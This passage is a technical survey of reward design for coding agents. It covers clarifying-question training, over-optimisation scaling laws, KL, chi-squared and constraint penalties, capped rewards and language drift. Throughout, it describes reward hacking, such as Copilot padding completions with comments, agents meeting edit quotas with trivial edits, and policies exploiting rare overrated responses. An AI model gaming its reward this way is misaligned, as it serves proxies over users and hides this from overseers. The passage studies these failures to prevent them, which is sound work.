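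Shaping preserves the best policy even when the reward is faulty, so if Composer's reward favoured endless questions, no potential could have fixed it. The penalty for interrupting a user, by contrast, is meant to change which policy is best.

Shaping can still help an agent learn faster. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for agents that learn estimates of the future reward from each action, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting with better estimates. The benefit is more limited with the policy gradient. When $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards from any turn to the end of the task add up to minus the potential at that turn. This sum is the same for every action available at that turn, so it works like a baseline, which can reduce noise but does not change the average update.

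### Experiments that train models to ask

Reinforcement learning has made models' questions more useful in several experiments. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), a model trained this way scored 0.65 on a writing task with missing information, compared with 0.50 for the original model and 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. In *SpeakRL* (2025), Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues raised the success rate on a set of booking tasks from 25.63 to 46.17 percent without lengthening the conversations.

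SpeakRL's reward scores the format of the response and the quality of the question, but not task success. The format score is highest when the response contains a question. The training dialogues were designed to leave something unclear, so a question was usually appropriate. On live traffic, where many requests are clear, the same reward would favour asking every time, however clear the request.

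The closest experiment to Composer's situation involves real software faults. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed information from bug reports and trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask for what was missing before a separate coding agent attempted the repair. Using the agent's success as the reward would have been too expensive, so they rewarded four properties of the questions instead. Questions should not ask for information already in the report, should be specific to the problem, should be ones the user can answer, and should seek the kinds of information most closely associated with successful repairs. The test used 250 bug reports:

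| | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Share of questions the user could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI without the reward for relevant information | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
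| Complete bug report | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41 percent fewer questions. It solved only three more bug reports than GPT-5, a difference that could easily be chance. A version trained without the reward for answerable questions raised the share of tasks solved by only two percentage points over asking nothing, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent. The evidence for this is weak, because that version's share of answerable questions was only three percentage points below the full version's, and the supervised model solved even fewer tasks although its share was slightly higher than the full version's.

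Three of the four rewards are shares of the questions asked, and the fourth is an average over those questions. Such measures can favour a few safe questions over a larger number of useful ones, much as average success per edit favours easy edits. They are also undefined when the model asks no questions, because they divide zero by zero, so the training system needs a separate rule. In one test case, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions the user could not answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think CLARITI asked nothing probably as a side effect of the reward, not because it had learned a policy of abstaining.

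In *Ask or Answer*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2026) use a reward much like the repaired one. Their system responds to health misinformation by either correcting the user now or asking another question. The reward for correcting is the quality of the response, and the reward for asking is the expected quality at the end of the conversation minus a penalty that grows with each question. The trained models used about 30 percent fewer turns than systems that always asked, with equal or slightly better quality.

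Whether this reward is better than a simple confidence rule depends on the penalty for each turn. With one base model and dataset, the trained system reached a quality of 0.72 in 3.56 turns, and the simple rule, which answered once the model was confident, reached 0.69 in 1.26 turns. The trained system used 2.3 more turns to gain 0.03, so the simple rule would be better if the penalty were more than about 0.013 per turn. With another combination of model and dataset, the simple rule already scored higher after the turn penalty, 0.74 against 0.73. The users were simulated and a language model judged the quality, so differences this small are weak evidence about real users.

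Training can also move a policy away from the best behaviour even when the reward is sound. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, built a game in which a shopper refers to an item and the model must either identify it or ask about one of its attributes. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. Without training, the model asked on 51.9 percent of requests that needed no question and failed to ask on 73.9 percent of those that needed one. Its average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 for never asking.

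Supervised training on ideal decisions raised the reward to 0.938. The researchers then trained that model further with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. In one of five runs, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end of training, it answered after one question in 84 percent of the cases that needed two or more. GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, whether the turn asks a useful question or a redundant one.

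One possible remedy is to credit each question separately. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) does this by adding a reward for the information each question gained, but this provides no signal when none of the sampled attempts contains a question. If a policy asks in only 1 percent of attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 15 percent chance of containing a question. A behaviour that has nearly disappeared can therefore be slow to return, even when the reward favours it.

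Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method leaves the language model frozen and trains only a small component that chooses between the model's proposed question and its proposed answer. All five runs ended at 0.940 or 0.941, and more than 99 percent of decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item is still possible. That rule is easy to learn in this game, because a guess between two items is worth 0 on average and a question that settles which item is right is worth 0.9. The game therefore doesn't test whether a model can hold back a question that would help slightly but isn't worth the interruption. The simulated shopper also always replies, and the model has no option to decline.

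The failed GRPO run would have been hard to spot from the reward alone. Its final reward was 0.881, only 0.057 below the starting model's, because fewer than one in ten requests needed a second question.

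## Limits on how far optimisation can move a model

A reward that scores every outcome can still contain undiscovered errors, so designers can also limit how far training moves the model.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a model can be optimised against a flawed reward before the reward stops being useful. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as correct. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of responses, then optimised language models against a smaller model's score while tracking the large model's score. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

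They plotted the scores against the *KL divergence* between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, then averages this over the new policy's responses. This average is zero if the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

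If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how much the true score gains early in training, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward's errors reduce that gain. The true score peaks when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and returns to its starting level when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, it peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 nats and returns to its starting level at about 148 nats.

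Gao and colleagues also tested *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one. The true score then followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, with different constants. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to reach the same point, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the true score peaked after 100 steps, the formula predicts that it would return to its starting level after about 270. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise sooner.

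In a live loop, users react to each new version of the model, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their reward models once on fixed data. New reactions can correct some errors as they appear, but not a gap in the reward like Composer's.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true score. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall in the true score.

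Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in true reward can be no larger than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the data justifies at most 0.69 more nats, and 500 times as much data justifies about 6.2.

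In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the best true score rose with the square root of $\log M$ as the number of comparisons, $M$, grew from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, this formula had an $R^2$ of 0.992, but plain $\log M$ fit almost as well (0.990). The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. The theory also assumes that nobody uses the rewards to choose which responses to compare. In a live loop, past rewards shape the policy and therefore the next batch of data, so the formula cannot be used to set a KL limit for a product like Composer.

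### A penalty for moving away

The most common limit subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - w\,D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $w$ is the penalty weight and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference checkpoint.

Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Whatever the penalty's weight, the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the model's win rate. The two findings are compatible, because stopping early also helps a run that would otherwise pass its peak.

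The penalty makes less difference when the policy barely moves. In *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026), which trained models to compose music under set rules, the same increase in weight cut the final KL divergence from 0.047 to 0.010 nats, but the share of mixed tasks that met the rules stayed between 60 and 66 percent. A tenfold increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, changed the divergence more, raising it from 0.006 to 0.157 nats.

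Training for code models also uses the KL penalty. *ExecuCritic* (2026) describes a small KL term that keeps a code generator from drifting into degenerate styles that its learned critic overrates. Cursor used KL regularisation in Composer 2's simulated training.

However, a KL penalty gives little protection to an action rate. Suppose the reference checkpoint edits code in 60 percent of responses and asks a question in the rest. If training halves the edit rate to 30 percent, the KL divergence in that choice is

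$$0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.6} + 0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.4} \approx 0.18 \text{ nats}$$

With a penalty weight of 0.05, this reduces the reward by only about 0.009 per response, because both actions were already common. Choosing the better of two responses moves a policy slightly further, by 0.19 nats according to the usual formula.

A small error in the reward is therefore enough to outweigh the penalty for the change. Under the penalty, the best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by $e^{R/w}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If questions score 0.063 more than edits, the best edit rate is 30 percent. On the scale of Jain's reward for Tab, 0.063 corresponds to about six percentage points in the chance of acceptance.

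With a weight of 0.5, the same error would lower the edit rate only to 57 percent. But the penalty would limit a real improvement of the same size just as strongly.

Harmless changes can also use up much more of the allowance. If an agent's wording shifts by 0.01 nats per token over a 500-token response, the total is 5 nats, 27 times as much as halving the edit rate uses. Gao and colleagues similarly note that some changes add KL divergence without affecting any reward, and that small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially.

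The penalty also has to measure distance from a frozen checkpoint. If the edit rate falls from 60 to 30 percent in 144 equal steps and each version is compared only with the previous one, the KL divergences add up to about 0.0013 nats, whereas comparing the final version with the original gives 0.18 nats.

Training systems estimate KL divergence from sampled responses, and these estimates can fail just when an action has almost disappeared. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* warns that a common estimator, k3, becomes extremely noisy when the divergence is large. For a sampled response with probability ratio $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, k3 is $r - 1 - \log r$. If the edit rate has fallen from 60 percent to 0.1 percent, the true divergence is 0.91 nats, but a batch with no edits gives an estimate of only 0.32. Counting edits directly would give a much clearer warning.

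An average can also hide movement. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents whose average KL divergence, reward and randomness stayed stable during training while the largest changes in probability kept growing in the contexts that followed tool calls. These contexts were often unlikely under the reference policy. Microsoft recommends monitoring them separately and calls KL caps and rollback essential parts of the training system. Its experiments were small, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

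Keeping a model close to a reference in one stage of training may not make the next stage safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training made reward hacking worse when reasoning models later adapted online. Products like Composer follow a similar sequence, with live training starting from a model trained elsewhere, so their engineers should test the penalty weight in the live stage too.

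### Rare responses with very large rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail even when the policy hardly changes, if the reward has *heavy-tailed* errors. This means that as errors get larger, their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose that, under the reference policy, the reward overrates a response by more than $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. For $t = 100$, this happens once in a million responses. A policy that gives such responses once in 100 raises its average reward by at least 1, even if the responses are useless, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. For $t = 10{,}000$, one such response in 10,000 produces the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats. As the errors get larger, fewer of these responses are enough for the same gain, and the KL divergence approaches zero.

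A coding reward could have this problem if it gave credit for every line a user keeps. A response that pasted in a 10,000-line library would receive as much reward as 1,000 ordinary ten-line edits.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, and the scores appeared mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best example in 1 percent of its responses would have gained less than 0.03 reward while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence, which is very little reward for that much divergence.

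If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can raise the true score without limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true scores fall. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors depend on quality, since responses that exploit the reward model also tend to be worse.

Their theorem does not explain Composer's falling edit rate. If Composer's reward resembled Jain's simplified one for Tab, which lies between −0.25 and 0.75, no rare response could raise the average reward much. The edit rate probably fell because of a modest error in the reward for a common choice. A KL penalty also handles such errors badly, for the reason given above.

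*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes two changes to the penalty, one of which is to compare the situations each policy reaches and the actions it takes over a whole task, known as its *occupancy measure*, instead of only its choices within each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy learned to give slightly less insulin at each step because the reward counted the cost of insulin. Its individual choices stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. A coding agent could similarly make small changes early in a task that lead to very different files later.

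They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - 1$$

This grows much faster when a rare action becomes common. The penalty uses its square root, which gives the following values for three changes:

| Change from the reference policy | KL divergence | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Edit rate falls from 60% to 30% | 0.18 | 0.61 |
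| Question rate rises from 3% to 40% | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| A response with a one in $10^{12}$ chance now appears once in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 100 |

Kwa and colleagues point out that their result also applies to KL divergence between visited states, so measuring divergence over states is not enough to avoid it. A chi-squared penalty avoids it if the reward's errors have a finite standard deviation $\sigma$, because the average error can then grow by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. But a shift between two common actions still incurs a fairly small penalty, as the first row of the table shows.

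Laidlaw and colleagues prove a minimum for the true improvement. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and let $g$ be the gain in the proxy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 2, the true reward rises by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may have become worse. A team needs an estimate of $r$ to use this formula, for example from human reviews of the reference checkpoint's work.

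In the diabetes simulation, the best occupancy penalty improved the true score from −72.6 to −47.6, while the usual KL penalty left it at −73.4. Training without a penalty gave −599. For single-turn chat, the two ways of measuring change are equivalent. The chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 there and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. These figures use the penalty weight that gave each method its best true reward. A product team would have to choose the weight without knowing that reward.

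In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the example, their guaranteed minimum for the true gain is only slightly higher, at 0.20 instead of 0.19. They report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five simulated environments, which is partly expected because their method optimises the worst case directly. They also found higher average rewards and less variation across many levels of correlation, which is better evidence that the method helps.

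### Holding a rate in place

Engineers who know that the edit rate should not fall below a certain level can make that a condition of training. The usual method gives the agent a bonus $\lambda$ for each response with an edit and adjusts the bonus after every checkpoint. For a minimum edit rate of 55 percent, the update is

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(0.55 - \text{observed edit rate})\right)$$

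where $\eta$ is the step size. If the observed edit rate is 45 percent and $\eta$ is 0.5, the bonus rises by $0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.05$. If the next checkpoint edits in 50 percent of its responses, the bonus rises by another 0.025. It stays level at 55 percent and falls when the edit rate is higher.

Unlike potential-based shaping, the bonus is meant to change which policy is best. Under Jain's simplified reward, a bonus above 0.25 makes an edit the user is certain to reject score higher than doing nothing. If maintaining the edit rate requires a bonus that large, engineers should look for a fault in the rest of the reward.

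A constraint on an overall rate can force unwanted behaviour when the mix of requests changes. In the earlier example, an agent's edit rate falls from 76 to 62 percent only because bug reports drop to 60 percent of requests. If a constraint required a rate of 76 percent, then even an agent that made edits in response to every bug report would also have to make them in response to 40 percent of general questions, twice the earlier share. A separate constraint for clear requests to change code would avoid this.

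The agent can also meet the quota with trivial edits. Suppose it edits code in 45 of 100 responses and asks questions in the other 55. If it also adds a code comment in ten of the responses that ask questions, its edit rate reaches 55 percent and the bonus stops rising, but users still get only 45 real edits. Requiring a minimum number of lasting edits per task makes this harder, particularly if reviewers check that the edits did what the user asked, but the bonus then depends on evidence that takes longer to collect.

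Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing limits and weights. This is largely true, but a sensible edit rate is easier to choose than a sensible bonus, because engineers can measure the edit rate of a checkpoint that served users well but can't find the correct bonus in any log.

### Capped rewards and groups of reward models

A cap limits how much the model can gain from any one response. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* found that a lower ceiling had much the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, reducing the proxy reward and improving the win rate. It recommends rewards that rise quickly at first and then level off, such as the sigmoid function

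$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-x_0)}}$$

where $x$ is the original score and $x_0$ is the score of a response from the reference model. A score equal to the reference earns 0.50, one that is 3 points higher earns 0.95, and one that is 6 points higher earns 0.998. The first 3 points add 0.45 and the next 3 add less than 0.05, so training has little reason to pursue extreme scores. Centring the curve on the reference score matters because the slope is then steepest where training begins. A version that rose slowly and then levelled off abruptly gave lower win rates early in training, and reward hacking followed later.

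Capping the reward for each response also prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe. Capping only the average reward is not enough, because a few enormous errors can still bring the average up to the cap. They warn that a cap can distort a reward when extreme outcomes are real. A share-trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. In coding, a cap on credit for large edits could give a difficult migration no more reward than a small repair.

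Caps offer little protection against an error like Composer's. If a question scores zero and a failed edit scores −0.25, both scores are well within any reasonable limit.

Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a score less when they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three rules from earlier research: take the average, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. In this invented example, the multiple is one:

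| | Scores from three models | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Response B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

B has the higher average score, but the two cautious rules favour A because one model gives B a low score. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, cautious rules could substantially reduce over-optimisation, especially when the preference data was noisy. Groups of models work better when each member is pretrained separately than when all members share a pretrained model and differ only in later training. Even then, they do not eliminate reward hacking, because all members share some errors.

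Disagreement between reward models can reveal an error only if at least one of them avoids it. Several reward models trained on Meta's Love reactions would probably all score replies higher for including a needless goodbye. Similarly, if Cursor trained several reward models only on reactions to edits, none would learn to penalise unnecessary questions.

### Penalties for one symptom

An early version of GitHub Copilot trained by reinforcement learning wrote longer completions with too many comments, which GitHub describes as reward hacking. The team added "comment guardrails" that penalise unnecessary commentary and keep completions concise. GitHub does not give the comment rate before or after the change, or identify the part of the reward that favoured length.

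Such a penalty works well if the unwanted behaviour has no close substitute. Otherwise, training can replace it with another unwanted behaviour. Suppose a reward gives 0.02 for each accepted line, and users accept needless comments as readily as useful code. A penalty of 0.03 gives each needless comment a net reward of -0.01, but a needless error check still gets 0.02, so training would favour error checks. Removing the reward for length would remove the incentive for both.

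GitHub can check for this by tracking completion length alongside the number of comments. If comments become rarer but completions stay as long and solve no more tasks, other padding has probably replaced the comments.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction did not reduce over-optimisation and might have made it worse. Smaller models and those with tighter KL limits relied more on simple features such as length. The paper studied a different kind of training from Copilot's, so its results do not show that GitHub's guardrail failed.

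The penalty also needs a rule for deciding which comments are unnecessary. If it applies to every comment, the model may stop explaining code that is hard to understand. If a classifier decides, its errors become part of the reward, and people have to check that the model still writes useful comments.

### What stability costs

Penalties on a model's language can also reduce its performance. R1-Zero, an early DeepSeek reasoning model, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A language penalty made the text more readable but harmed performance. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2 October 2026) recounts this case and offers a proof that some such loss of performance is unavoidable.

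They define language drift as the average KL divergence from human language to the model's output, with the human distribution first:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D\left(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The output includes both the reasoning and the final answer. The theory assumes that the vocabulary and output lengths are finite and that every possible output has a nonzero chance of appearing. In the training data, every answer likewise has a nonzero chance of being marked correct, though the chances are not equal on any prompt. The reward is 1 for the correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so it does not directly reward the reasoning.

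Under these assumptions, reinforcement learning can increase drift without limit while reward rises or stays level. Supervised fine-tuning cannot, because its target includes the reasoning text. A further theorem shows that any limit on drift can be loosened enough to raise the maximum reward.

The reason lies in how the best policy treats wrong answers. To get the highest reward, it puts all its probability on the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, and the KL divergence becomes infinite as the model's probability for those answers approaches zero. For example, suppose a problem has two possible answers, and people choose the right one 90 percent of the time. Ignoring the small chance that the wrong answer is marked correct, the model's reward is its own chance of choosing the right one:

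| Model's chance of the right answer | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 nats |
| 0.9999 | 0.60 nats |
| 0.999999 | 1.06 nats |

In this example, the model gives fewer wrong answers without needing to change its wording. The last step adds 0.46 nats of drift but only 0.0001 of reward, so a drift limit of 0.60 nats would barely reduce the reward.

Sullivan and Koller accept that changes in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem, and that the theorem does not establish how steep the trade-off is. They argue that the reasoning still matters on problems people usually get wrong. If the model writes the same mistaken reasoning as people but then gives the right answer, its words no longer mean what they appear to mean.

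Their experiments tested whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to follow, but not whether limiting drift reduces reward. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, and other models read part of the reasoning and guessed the answer. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, but for Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. This fits Sullivan and Koller's suggestion that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour, though three small models and one dataset provide only limited support.

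The theorem matters for a live coding agent if engineers want to keep its reasoning readable while training it on harder tasks, because a strict limit could then prevent real improvement. But the theorem treats correct answers as the goal, so under its assumptions a higher reward always means a better model. On Gao and colleagues' curves, the true score peaks and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, so a limit that lowers the proxy reward can leave users better off. This favours looser limits where the reward is reliable, for example because thorough tests check the code, and tighter ones where it depends on quick user reactions.

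The theorem also does not imply that holding an action rate steady must lower the reward. Two policies can act at different rates and earn the same reward, as the two Tab checkpoints in the earlier example did. Constraining the number of suggestions to the older checkpoint's level would not have lowered the reward.
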